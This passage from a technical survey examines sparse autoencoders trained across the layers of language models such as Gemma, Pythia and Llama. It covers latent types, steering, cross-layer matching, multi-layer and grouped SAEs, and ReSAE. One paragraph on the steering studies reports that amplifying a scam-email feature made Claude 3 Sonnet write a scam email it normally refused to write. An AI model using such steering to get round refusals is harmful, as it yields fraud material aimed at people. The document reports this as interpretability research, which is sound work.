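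In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have 26 and 42 layers. They rescaled the activations, whose lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers. At each depth, they varied the sparsity penalty and plotted how much the loss increases at each level of sparsity (L0). Comparing these curves is fairer than comparing one SAE per layer, because two SAEs with different L0 can lie on the same curve. Lieberum and colleagues describe the performance as consistent and smoothly varying across the models. These results show no sign of a sharp boundary between early, middle and late layers, at least in how well SAEs reconstruct them.

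A fixed dictionary size can still distort the comparison. If middle layers contain more distinct features, a dictionary of 16,000 latents will miss more of them there, and the middle will seem harder to reconstruct. One way to check is to measure how much a larger dictionary improves reconstruction at each depth. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the material for this. It includes SAEs on all layers of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with a wider range of dictionary sizes and sparsity levels at four depths in each model.

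Training SAEs on every layer takes a lot of computation. The first Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release and over 30 million latents, though Lieberum and colleagues expect that many of the latents overlap. Training the SAEs took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

### What latents respond to at different depths

In the first layers, many latents respond to a single token or to forms of one word. One latent in layer 0 of a Gemma 2 model activates on "in" inside words such as "elastin" and "fibrillin", and one in layer 1 activates on "cleared" and "clearing". At layer 2 of GPT-2 small, Bloom found a latent that activates on "c" when the tokenizer has split it from the rest of a word. We expect latents like this in layers where the model is still joining word pieces.

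Latents in the middle layers more often respond to a topic or the meaning of a passage. One at layer 5 of GPT-2 small activates over short stretches of text where somebody thanks or apologises. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found latents for Brexit, pandemics and particular wars. In the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a latent for security flaws in code also responds to abstract discussion of such flaws.

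Late latents are often easier to understand by the tokens they promote than by the tokens they activate on. For example, a latent at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B promotes "hair" and its variants but activates most strongly on other tokens. It presumably activates when "hair" is likely to come next, much like the prediction neurons in late MLPs.

There are exceptions in both directions. A latent for "President" at layer 2 of GPT-2 small already promotes the first names of presidents, and one at layer 10 responds to violence and conflict in general. Bloom presents the GPT-2 latents as anecdotal examples, and a few memorable latents per layer can't show how common each kind is.

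### Describing the input or driving the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this difference on 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They applied the logit lens to each latent's direction to list the 20 tokens it promotes most, then calculated two scores from this list.

The input score measures whether the latent responds to the tokens on its list. The researchers took up to 100 sentences that activate the latent and found the token with the strongest activation in each. The score is the proportion of these tokens that are on the list.

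The output score measures whether the latent makes the model produce the tokens on its list. The researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increased the latent's activation by ten times the largest activation of any latent. They then found the listed token that the model ranked highest and calculated

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The score is the change in this value, which in practice is almost the same as the change in the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 can't rank below 100th, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is at least 0.9996.

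Two latents from Gemma 2 2B show the contrast:

| Latent | Tokens on its list | Input score | Output score | Effect of increasing it strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, number 9508 | "primary" and variants | 0.82 | 0.000005 | The model repeats "school" |
| Layer 22, number 8827 | "hair" and variants | 0 | 0.81 | The model repeats "hair" |

In the first half of both models, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Between half and two-thirds of the way up, the typical latent scored low on both. In the last third, latents tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Most latents scored high on one measure or neither, and about 60% had an output score below 0.01.

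The "primary" latent has a strong effect on the output despite its tiny output score. It seems to make the model behave as if the last word had been "primary", so the model continues with "school", which isn't on the latent's list. The score misses any effect on tokens outside that list. A latent for sarcasm or for flaws in code would probably score low on both measures, since no short list of tokens represents either idea. We would expect low scores in the middle layers from abstract latents, but also from latents that the logit lens misreads.

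The high input scores in early layers may also depend on Gemma using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which makes a direction for the current token promote that token under the logit lens. Arad and colleagues take the coherent token lists in layers 0 and 1 as a sign that the lens works in those layers. In a model with separate matrices, such as Pythia, the same kind of latent could have a meaningless list and an input score of zero.

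### Which latents are useful for steering?

Steering means changing a model's internal activations as it generates text, to push the text towards a concept. When Arad and colleagues steered with all their sampled latents, a 20-token continuation contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. When they used only latents with output scores of at least 0.9, the average rose to 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random instead made no significant difference.

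Depth accounts for part of this improvement. Latents from later layers averaged about 0.8 before filtering by output score and between 1.1 and 1.4 after. But the output score and this measure of success both count tokens from the same list, so their agreement is not that surprising.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a better test because another language model rates the text. The ratings cover whether the text contains the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the averages were:

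| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered result with the original AxBench figures. Compared with their own unfiltered result, the score improved 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The filtered averages also appear to leave out concepts whose latents scored too low, which would make the task easier than steering towards every concept.

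Without filtering, latents from layer 31 worked better for steering than those from layer 20, which is almost exactly halfway through the model. After filtering, the layer 20 latents worked better. Layer 20 seems to have fewer latents that are good for steering, but its best ones are at least as effective as those from a late layer. So it is probably better to choose latents by their measured effect than by depth.

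*Scaling Monosemanticity*, the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, also successfully steered the model using latents from its middle layer. Holding a latent for scam emails at ten times its maximum activation made the model write a scam email, which it normally refused to do. This latent changes the model's behaviour without corresponding to any single next token.

Selecting latents by their activations alone seems to be a weakness of other methods too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several tasks, the latents whose activations correlated most closely with a behaviour weren't the most effective set for steering. The paper suggests adding latents whose directions are similar to that of a probe for the behaviour, since an SAE may have split one feature across several latents.

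### Matching latents between layers

Comparing types of latent doesn't show whether a particular feature persists from one layer to the next. Separately trained SAEs number their latents arbitrarily, so latent 412 at layer 5 has no special relation to latent 412 at layer 6. Bloom's suite has 294,912 latents, and Bloom suggested that other researchers look for the redundant ones. Lieberum and colleagues list matching latents across adjacent layers as an open problem. *Mechanistic Permutability*, by Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, proposes a method for doing this.

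Two latents can match by having similar directions or by activating on the same tokens. The toy models from the first section show how these two measures can disagree. In the rotating model, a feature activates on the same tokens before and after a layer but its direction changes, while in the quotation example the tokens change and the direction stays the same. Only latents that match on both measures are good evidence of a shared format.

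The similarity between two latents also has to be compared with what chance would produce. When He and colleagues drew 32,768 random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the largest cosine between any two was 0.09. A cosine of 0.3 between latents at neighbouring layers would therefore be far above chance, but the two directions would still be more than 70 degrees apart, and a dictionary shared between the layers would need a much closer match.

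On the other hand, latents can fail to match even when the model's features haven't changed. He et al. compared two SAEs trained on the same layer, one using TopK and one using a sparsity penalty, and found that their latents were much more similar than chance but not identical. SAEs of different sizes can also divide the same content differently. For example, the larger SAE at layer 15 has a latent just for Brexit, while the closest latent in the smaller ones covers historical movements in general.

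A fair test would train three SAEs with the same settings, two on layer 5 and one on layer 6. If 70% of latents have a close match between the two layer 5 SAEs, and 65% have one between a layer 5 SAE and the layer 6 SAE, the two layers represent features in nearly the same way. Without the layer 5 comparison, a researcher could wrongly conclude that 35% of the features had appeared or disappeared between the layers.

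### Do early features return at the end?

Applying one layer's SAE to other layers is another way to look for persistent features. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) did this in Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers. Many latents from SAEs trained at layers 0 and 2 were active in the first layers, became inactive in the middle layers, and partly returned in the last ones. Latents from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near the layers where their SAEs were trained, while those from layer 30 were active across a broader range of late layers.

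Sawmya and colleagues conclude that the network temporarily hides early features during its middle computation and restores them for the final prediction. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that early and late layers both represent details of individual tokens. In that case, a direction could represent "the current token is *energy*" in early layers and "the next token is *energy*" in late ones, so the same latent would reappear even though the original information had not.

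Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so this double meaning isn't built into its architecture, and training would have had to make the directions similar. One could distinguish the explanations by checking which questions activate the returning latents, which a count of active latents doesn't show. If they are the same questions as before, the original information may have returned. If they are questions where the model predicts the corresponding token next, the direction has a new meaning.

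The apparent disappearance could also result from the SAE's unusually small size. It had 512 latents, far fewer than the stream's 5,120 dimensions, and K was 1, so only one latent could be active for each question. The proportion of active latents is therefore the share of latents that were the top latent for at least one question.

Suppose three latents read the first, second and third coordinates:

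| Layers | Two questions | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | Second and third |
| Middle | (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) | First, for both |
| Last | (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | Second and third |

The information that the second and third latents represent never changes, even though the latents seem to disappear and return. A large component that all questions share is enough to hide them in the middle. Something similar could well happen in Pythia-12B, because most of the early latents become inactive after layer 3, and the two high-variance dimensions that Belrose and colleagues found appear at layer 4. Repeating the experiment without these dimensions, or with a larger K, would show how much of the effect remains.

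It is also uncertain what these features represent. Sawmya and colleagues used only the last token of each exam question and labelled latents automatically. They checked each label on just five questions that activated the latent and five that didn't. One latent they counted under chemistry is labelled "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis". The study is good evidence that SAEs from different layers respond to different parts of the stream, but weak evidence that knowledge of a subject disappears and then returns.

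### Why choose one middle layer?

Some of the largest SAE projects have trained on a single layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. The team chose the middle layer because they expected it to contain interesting, abstract features, and the residual stream because it is smaller than the MLP's hidden layer, so training takes less compute.

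Their other reason is what they call cross-layer superposition, where several layers each write part of one feature. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 8 write a feature in the same direction at strengths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The feature has strength 0.3 in layer 6's output but 0.8 in the residual stream after layer 6, because the stream adds up everything written so far. An SAE trained on the stream at that point can therefore capture more of the feature than one trained only on layer 6's output, but it still misses the 0.2 that layer 8 adds. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that features partly represented by later layers will be impossible to interpret properly.

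An SAE trained on a middle layer can also miss features that exist in only a few layers. If an early layer represents a word fragment and a later one replaces it with the whole word, the middle-layer SAE may never learn a feature for the fragment. It also can't capture features that only appear in late layers, such as one that helps choose between two next tokens. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 SAEs on a later layer, about five-sixths of the way through the model, according to He and colleagues. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma 2, we would expect more latents in these SAEs to represent next-token predictions than in SAEs trained on a middle layer.

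Templeton and colleagues believe they found only a small fraction of the features, even at their chosen layer. They estimate that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training the model did, which they consider unworkable without much more efficient methods.

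## Can one sparse autoencoder serve several layers?

Sharing one SAE across several layers would remove the need to match latents between layers, because each latent would have the same direction at every layer. But if a feature's direction differs between layers, a shared SAE needs a separate latent for each direction.

### Training on every layer at once

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream after every layer of a model. The SAE treats each layer's vector as a separate example and has no information about which layer the vector came from. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so one billion tokens of text give 12 billion training examples. The SAE for this model has 49,152 latents (64 for each dimension of the stream) and keeps the 32 most active for each vector.

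Vectors from later layers are much longer, so an ordinary squared error would give those layers too much weight. Suppose the activations have a variance of 4 at layer 2 and 400 at layer 11, and the SAE fails to reconstruct a tenth of the variance at each. The squared errors are then 0.4 and 40. Reducing the error at layer 11 by 1% would lower the loss as much as eliminating the error at layer 2, so training would mostly improve the reconstruction at layer 11.

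Lawson and colleagues standardise the vectors to zero mean and unit variance before encoding them. This doesn't solve the problem by itself, because they return the reconstruction to the original scale before measuring the error. They therefore train on the FVU, which divides the squared error by the variance, so both layers in the example contribute 0.1.

The results below are averages over all layers, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at a time:

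| Model | FVU | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

The SAEs do about equally well on all the Pythia models, but their results on the other models vary a lot. Llama has the worst reconstruction and the smallest loss increase. Gemma has by far the largest loss increase, even though its SAE trained on about 2.5 billion tokens instead of one billion.

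To find out whether sharing one SAE across layers makes it perform worse, Lawson and colleagues also trained single-layer SAEs with the same settings on the three smallest Pythia models. At each layer they compared, the multi-layer SAE did about as well as the SAE trained on that layer alone. This is a good result, because the multi-layer SAE has to cover up to 24 layers with no more latents than each single-layer SAE has for one. But nobody has shown that the result extends to larger models, and the figures for Gemma give some reason to doubt that it does.

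Training the multi-layer SAE takes about as much computation as training one SAE per layer on the same text, because it processes every layer's vector for every token. However, it leaves researchers with fewer latents to store and interpret, which for Pythia-160M would mean 49,152 instead of 589,824.

### Do the latents stay active from layer to layer?

Lawson and colleagues found that a shared latent was usually active at only one layer for any one token, although most latents were active at several layers over a large sample of text. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and remain active for many layers after that, as it should if information stays in the residual stream until a layer deletes it.

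To measure this, they treated each latent's activity as a distribution over layer numbers and calculated its variance. Suppose a latent in a 12-layer model is equally active at layers 2 and 3 for the token "Paris", and at layers 8 and 9 for "Rome". The variance of the layer number is 0.25 for each token alone and 9.25 for the two together. If the combined activity of all latents is spread evenly over the 12 layers, the total variance is 11.9. The latent's variance over both tokens is then 78% of the total, but its variance for a single token is only 3% of its variance over both.

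If a latent instead stayed active from layer 2 to the end for "Paris" and from layer 8 to the end for "Rome", the variance for a single token would average 73% of the latent's total variance.

The real latents resemble the first case. Over 10 million tokens, a latent's variance averaged 54–88% of the total, depending on the model, while the variance for a single token was only about 1–10% of the latent's variance.

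Some of the trends depend on the measure. With more latents in the dictionary, the first percentage, which is based on variance, rises. This suggests that each latent spreads over more of the model. But each latent is regularly active at fewer layers, and the entropy of its distribution over layers falls. The measures can disagree because variance depends on how far apart the layers are. Lawson and colleagues point out that a latent active at layers 0 and 5 has a higher variance than one active at layers 2, 3 and 4.

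### What this says about a shared format

The spread over many tokens, in which the same direction is useful at many depths, does not by itself show that the layers share a format. The rotating model from the first section produces the same pattern without a shared format.

Suppose four latents point right, up, left and down in the plane of the rotation. If a token's vector points right at layer 1, it points up at layer 2, left at layer 3 and down at layer 4, so each latent is active for this token at exactly one layer. Other tokens start in the other three directions, so over many tokens each latent is active equally often at all four layers, even though the meaning of each direction changes from one layer to the next.

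The variance can't rule this out. That would require checking whether similar texts activate a latent at each layer, as with the latents that seemed to return at the end of Pythia-12B.

It is equally hard to interpret why a feature is active at only a few layers for a single token. A rotation could cause this, or a layer might delete the feature or replace it with something else. It could also happen when the feature hasn't changed. For example, if a feature's strength stays at 4 while the stream grows from length 20 to length 80, the feature is a quarter as strong as before after standardisation. With K = 32, the SAE drops it if 32 newer features are now stronger, although later layers can still use it. A larger K would make this less likely, so if this is a major cause, the activity for a single token should spread over more layers as K increases.

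Lawson and colleagues checked whether the SAE might learn several slightly different copies of a feature for different layers, which would be one sign of a changing format. They measured the cosine similarity between all pairs of latents and compared the results with those from artificial dictionaries that contained noisy copies. The copies produced a clear group of pairs with a cosine of about 0.5, but the real SAEs had few such pairs. This suggests that small rotations between layers aren't filling the dictionary with near-duplicates. It doesn't rule out large rotations, since two latents for a feature that has turned by 90 degrees would have a cosine of zero.

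### Why aligning the layers changed little

If latents switch off mainly because the format changes between layers, translating every layer into a common format should keep them active across more layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, which maps each layer to the last layer's format. They applied the map to each vector before the encoder and its inverse after the decoder. In the rotating model, a perfect map would keep each latent active at all four layers for the same token.

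The effect was modest. As expected, a latent's activity for a single token spread over more layers. But a latent's variance over many tokens fell to 37–41% of the total, so by this measure the latents became more specialised by layer.

One possible explanation is that features fade or disappear mainly for reasons other than the format. Another is that the tuned lens is the wrong tool. It is trained only to make each layer's prediction match the final one, so the training does not specifically align features that don't affect the current prediction. It also translates everything into the format of the last layer, which is probably the least typical.

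A second experiment supports the doubts about the tuned lens. Lawson and colleagues applied single-layer SAEs for Pythia-70M to layers they weren't trained on, with and without the lens. The SAEs did worse with the lens, though they should have done better if it aligned the features. A map trained to predict one layer's vectors from another's would be a fairer test of whether alignment helps.

The lens also had odd effects on the reconstruction:

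| Model | FVU without lens | FVU with lens | Loss increase without lens | Loss increase with lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.414 | 0.827 |

For Pythia-410M, the FVU improved while the loss increase doubled. This can happen because Lawson and colleagues measured the FVU before reversing the map and the loss afterwards. If the map shrinks some direction to a tenth of its length, an error of 0.1 in that direction looks negligible, but reversing the map turns it into an error of 1. The negative figure for Pythia-160M would mean the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than with its own activations, which surprised the researchers.

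### Applying one layer's SAE to another layer

When Lawson and colleagues applied single-layer SAEs unchanged to other layers of the Pythia models, each SAE worked best on its own layer. The multi-layer SAE was more consistent across layers than any single-layer SAE. In Pythia-410M, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) changed sharply between the SAEs trained on layers 4 and 5, so the boundary between formats may be fairly abrupt in that model.

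*Group-SAE* cites an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers in which SAEs transferred to earlier and later layers of the same model. Reconstruction got worse for more distant layers, and the loss of quality correlated with the angular distance between the layers' vectors.

These results fit a format that changes gradually over most of the model. But an SAE can also fail at another layer because that layer contains features that were absent from the layer it was trained on, even if all the features from the original layer keep their directions. Measuring the error separately for features that exist at both layers would help distinguish these two explanations, although the researcher would first need a way to identify those features.

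### Sharing an SAE within a group of similar layers

If an SAE works better on nearby layers than on distant ones, a compromise is to group the layers and train one SAE per group. *Group-SAE* does this for Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. It starts with each layer in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the largest angular distance between any layer in one and any layer in the other (complete linkage).

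To choose the number of groups, G, the researchers define the average maximum angular distance (AMAD). They find the largest distance between any two layers within each group, D, and average it over the groups:

AMAD = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_G)/G

They then take the smallest number of groups for which AMAD is below 0.2. A group with only one layer has D = 0.

An invented model with five layers shows how this works. The angular distances between its layers are:

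| | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Layer 2 | | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Layer 3 | | | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Layer 4 | | | | 0.14 |

Layers 3 and 4 are closest, so they merge first. Layer 2 joins them next, because its largest distance to either is 0.17, while layer 5's is 0.19. Layer 5 then joins at 0.24 and layer 1 at 0.46. The possible groupings are:

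| G | Groups | Largest D | AMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4}, {5} | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 3 | {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5} | 0.17 | 0.057 |
| 2 | {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5} | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The rule chooses two groups because their AMAD of 0.12 is well below 0.2. The average is that low only because layer 1 is in a group by itself, which contributes a zero. The other group, whose SAE serves all the remaining layers, has a distance of 0.24. If the average included only groups with more than one layer, the rule would choose three groups.

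This also affects one of the real models, Pythia-160M, for which the rule chooses six groups with an AMAD of 0.179. One of these groups has a single layer, and the other five have an average D of about 0.215, which is above the threshold. If single-layer groups were left out of the average, the rule would choose eight or nine groups for the model's first eleven layers, and most of the saving would disappear.

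### How much does grouping save?

Let A be the cost of running the model to collect its activations, and T the cost of training one SAE. With L layers, the proportion of computation saved is

1 − (A + G·T)/(A + L·T)

Every SAE trains on one billion tokens, whether it serves one layer or several. For each token, a shared SAE receives the vector from one randomly chosen layer in its group, so each layer in a group of four contributes about 250 million vectors. Grouping therefore saves computation, while the multi-layer SAE does not, because it uses every layer's vector for every token.

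For Pythia-160M, the total falls from 1.34 to 0.77 quintillion operations, a reduction of 42.5%. The reductions for the two larger models are 53.3% and 53.7%. These figures leave out the last layer, which needs its own SAE in any case. Including it would lower the reduction for Pythia-160M to about 39%.

Compared with a full-sized SAE for every layer, the chosen groups had an FVU about 0.015 higher. They also increased the model's loss by about 0.6 percentage points more. The researchers then compared their method with two others that use the same amount of computation, one with groups of nearly equal size and one with a smaller SAE for every layer. The loss figures here are percentages of the model's original loss:

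| Model | Measure | Groups chosen by AMAD | Equal-sized groups | Smaller SAE per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | FVU | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| | Loss increase | 6.01% | 5.40% | 7.37% |
| Pythia-410M | FVU | 0.138 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| | Loss increase | 5.94% | 6.01% | 7.10% |
| Pythia-1B | FVU | 0.182 | 0.189 | 0.188 |
| | Loss increase | 6.43% | 6.63% | 8.10% |

Both kinds of grouping clearly increase the loss less than the smaller SAEs do. Choosing the groups by angular distance improves reconstruction slightly in all three models, but it makes little difference to the loss, which is lower with equal-sized groups in Pythia-160M. So most of the benefit seems to come from sharing an SAE between neighbouring layers rather than from exactly where the groups begin and end.

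For Pythia-160M, the two groupings must be very similar. Dividing eleven layers into six nearly equal groups gives five pairs and one single layer, and the AMAD method chose the same group sizes. The groupings can differ only in which layer is alone and how the others pair up around it. Their results still differ by 0.6 percentage points, which suggests either that some layers benefit much more than others from having their own SAE, or that results vary by this much between training runs.

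The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to train a full-sized SAE for each layer on less text. With about 545 million tokens per layer instead of one billion, eleven SAEs for Pythia-160M would take no more training compute than the six shared ones. If the eleven performed as well as the six, the saving would come from shorter training instead of from anything the layers have in common.

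The threshold of 0.2 is also less well supported than the grouping. The researchers chose it because reconstruction, loss and interpretability all began to worsen faster at about that value, but they observed this in the same three models they used to evaluate the method. Testing the threshold on Gemma or Llama would show whether it generalises.

The latents of the shared SAEs seem about as easy to interpret as those of single-layer SAEs. The researchers sampled 64 latents from each SAE, had a language model describe what activated them, and tested whether a second model could use the descriptions to recognise new examples. The scores hardly changed until AMAD rose above 0.2. Within a group of layers, each latent tended to be most active at one layer but also active at its neighbours, and latents were active across more layers in the larger models.

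### Which layers end up together?

The chosen groups, with layers counted from 1, are:

| Model | Layers | Groups | AMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 1–2, 3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9, 10–11 | 0.179 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–11, 12–13, 14–16, 17–19, 20–21, 22–23 | 0.187 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 1–2, 3–5, 6–9, 10–11, 12–13, 14–15 | 0.191 |

In the two larger models, the biggest groups are in the middle but contain only four layers. In Pythia-160M, no group has more than two. If the middle layers formed one consistent block, we would expect one large group with a few small ones at the ends. When all the layers except the last share one group, the largest angular distance is between 0.45 and 0.48, so the most distant layers are almost at right angles.

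The vectors therefore change a lot across the middle of these models, but this, like low cosine similarity, doesn't show that the format changes too. The SAEs are a more direct test, and they did worst when one SAE served all the layers in the study.

Differences in training data and dictionary size may explain why that last result seems to conflict with the multi-layer SAE, which did about as well as separate SAEs. In *Group-SAE*, a single SAE for eleven layers was trained on only about 91 million vectors from each layer and had 16 latents per dimension. Lawson and colleagues trained the multi-layer SAE on a billion vectors from each layer and gave it 64 latents per dimension. One SAE may therefore work reasonably well for the whole model if it has enough latents and training data. It would then save storage and labelling, but not much computation.

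### Do the first and last layers need their own SAEs?

Both papers treat the last layer differently from the others. Lawson and colleagues included it when training their multi-layer SAEs and excluded it only when comparing them with single-layer SAEs. They reasoned that its output represents only the next-token prediction, so it probably has a different structure that would distort the comparison. *Group-SAE* leaves the last layer out of all groups and recommends a separate SAE for it, because its output is in the format of the unembedding and showed a distinct pattern of reconstruction errors.

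Leaving out the last layer is sensible and fits the sharp final change that Belrose and colleagues measured. But neither paper reports how much the last layer harms a shared SAE. One could measure this by training two multi-layer SAEs, one with the last layer and one without, and comparing them on all the other layers. If both did equally well, including the last layer would do little harm.

There is some evidence that the last layer is difficult to include. In Pythia-70M, the largest multi-layer SAEs reconstructed it worse than smaller ones did. Lawson and colleagues attribute this to latents that stopped activating. Their training loss has an extra term to revive such latents, but that term uses the ordinary squared error, so the long vectors from the last layer influence it more than those from other layers. The training method, rather than the layer's format, could therefore be partly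 responsible for the poor result.

Neither paper tests whether the first layer needs its own SAE. Lawson and colleagues always include its output with the others, and the AMAD method groups the first layer with the second in all three Pythia models. The distances between layers don't make the first layer look unusual. Layers 1 and 2 are the closest pair in Pythia-160M, at about 0.19. In Pythia-1B, they are about 0.21 apart, and several other pairs are closer.

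This is surprising, given how badly models fail without their first layer. A likely reason is that both papers use the residual stream *after* each layer. If layer 1 converts embeddings into the format of the residual stream, that conversion has happened before the first vector in their data. To test for a break between the embedding and the output of layer 1, a shared SAE would also have to be trained on the embedding itself, h₀. The groups in Pythia therefore suggest only that the outputs of the first two layers are similar.

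Llama 3.2 3B's multi-layer SAE has a larger share of latents that are active only at the first layer than the other models' SAEs. This may mean that layer 1's output contains much that later layers' outputs don't. If so, training a separate SAE for layer 1 could free those latents for the other layers.

In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE only on layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They chose this range because Lad and colleagues had linked the early layers to detokenization and the late ones to next-token prediction, but they didn't test whether including those layers would have made the SAE worse.

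For each token, RouteSAE uses the vector from only one layer. A small router adds up the vectors from all the layers in the range, computes a probability for each layer, and picks the layer with the highest probability. It then multiplies that layer's vector by the probability before the SAE reconstructs it. The aim is to catch each feature at the layer where it is strongest.

The training loss doesn't really reward this. It measures how well the SAE reconstructs the scaled vector, so the router can lower the loss by choosing layers that are easy to reconstruct or by keeping the probabilities low. Halving the vector's length at the same relative error cuts the squared error to a quarter. In practice, the router gave the most weight to layers near the two edges of its range.

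With 64 active latents, Shi and colleagues found 22.5% more interpretable features with RouteSAE than with an ordinary SAE trained at about three quarters of the model's depth. GPT-4o's average interpretability rating on a sample of 100 features was also 22.3% higher. But a version that weighted all layers equally also received higher ratings than the ordinary SAE and sometimes produced more features than the learned router. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on several layers, regardless of how they are selected. RouteSAE also can't replace a set of SAEs for every layer, because it explains only one layer's vector for each token.

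### Training only on what is new

The methods described so far try to make one dictionary cover several layers. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a separate SAE for each layer it studies, but removes the part of the vector that an earlier layer already predicts. The name is short for "residualized SAE".

They first select a few layers and fit a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts each selected layer's vector from the previous one's. The later SAE then trains only on the remainder:

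remainder = h_later − (A·h_earlier + c)

Suppose the vector is (3, 1) at layer 6 and (3, 5) at layer 12, and the map keeps the first coordinate and doubles the second. The map predicts (3, 2) for layer 12, which leaves a remainder of (0, 3) that the SAE can represent with a single latent. To reconstruct the full vector at layer 12, the method applies the map to the reconstruction of layer 6 and adds the SAE's output.

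Unlike the shared SAEs, this method doesn't require the layers to use the same directions. In the rotating model, the map would learn the rotation and leave no remainder. The maps are also much smaller than the dictionaries. For Pythia-1.4B, each map is a matrix of about 4.2 million numbers, while each SAE has about 268 million weights. The maps that Poduval and colleagues fitted in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B explained a large share of the later layer's variance, though in Gemma they explained less for layers further apart. This shows that much of a later vector can be predicted from an earlier one, but not that the two layers share a format.

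The main test replaced several layers with their reconstructions at once. In one version, every SAE received activations from the intact model. In the other, the replacements were made in sequence, so each later SAE received a stream that earlier replacements had changed. The second version is harder because an ordinary SAE may never have been trained on such vectors. A ReSAE subtracts the part that it can predict from the previous reconstruction, which should keep its input closer to its training data.

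Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of latents and the same K:

| Measure | Model | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Pythia-1.4B | 82–90% | 78–86% |
| Loss increase with layers replaced in sequence | Gemma 2 9B | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent | Gemma 2 9B | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| Success at removing a misleading cue (K = 160, latents removed at every selected layer) | Pythia-1.4B | −0.013 | −0.124 |

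The ReSAEs explained less of the variance but damaged Gemma's predictions much less. Poduval and colleagues take this as evidence that ReSAEs capture information the model uses rather than information it only carries forward to later layers. But in Pythia, the advantage depended on K, the number of active latents. When the researchers replaced layers in sequence, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents, and ReSAEs did better only at K = 160 and 320.

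The comparison isn't quite equal, because a ReSAE reconstruction also uses the latents of all the earlier selected layers. At the fourth layer in Pythia, with K = 40, a ReSAE reconstruction can use up to 160 active latents, while an ordinary SAE uses only 40. Both methods have the same total number of active latents across the four layers, but ReSAEs can reuse those from earlier layers. Comparing the methods at the same number of latents per reconstructed vector would show how much of the improvement comes from this reuse.

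The last row of the table reports a test of whether researchers can remove a misleading cue from a classifier without damaging the information the classifier needs. ReSAEs usually did worse on this test in Pythia. One possible reason is that the cue enters the stream at an early layer and the map carries it forward, so the later ReSAEs have few latents for it. Removing the latents that seem related to the cue could then remove useful information instead.

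ReSAEs also change what a latent means. In an ordinary SAE at layer 12, a latent for Brexit activates when the residual stream represents Brexit along that latent's direction. In a ReSAE, it activates when the amount of that feature at layer 12 differs from the amount predicted from layer 6. This makes ReSAEs useful for finding what the layers in between have added, but less useful for reading everything the model represents at layer 12.

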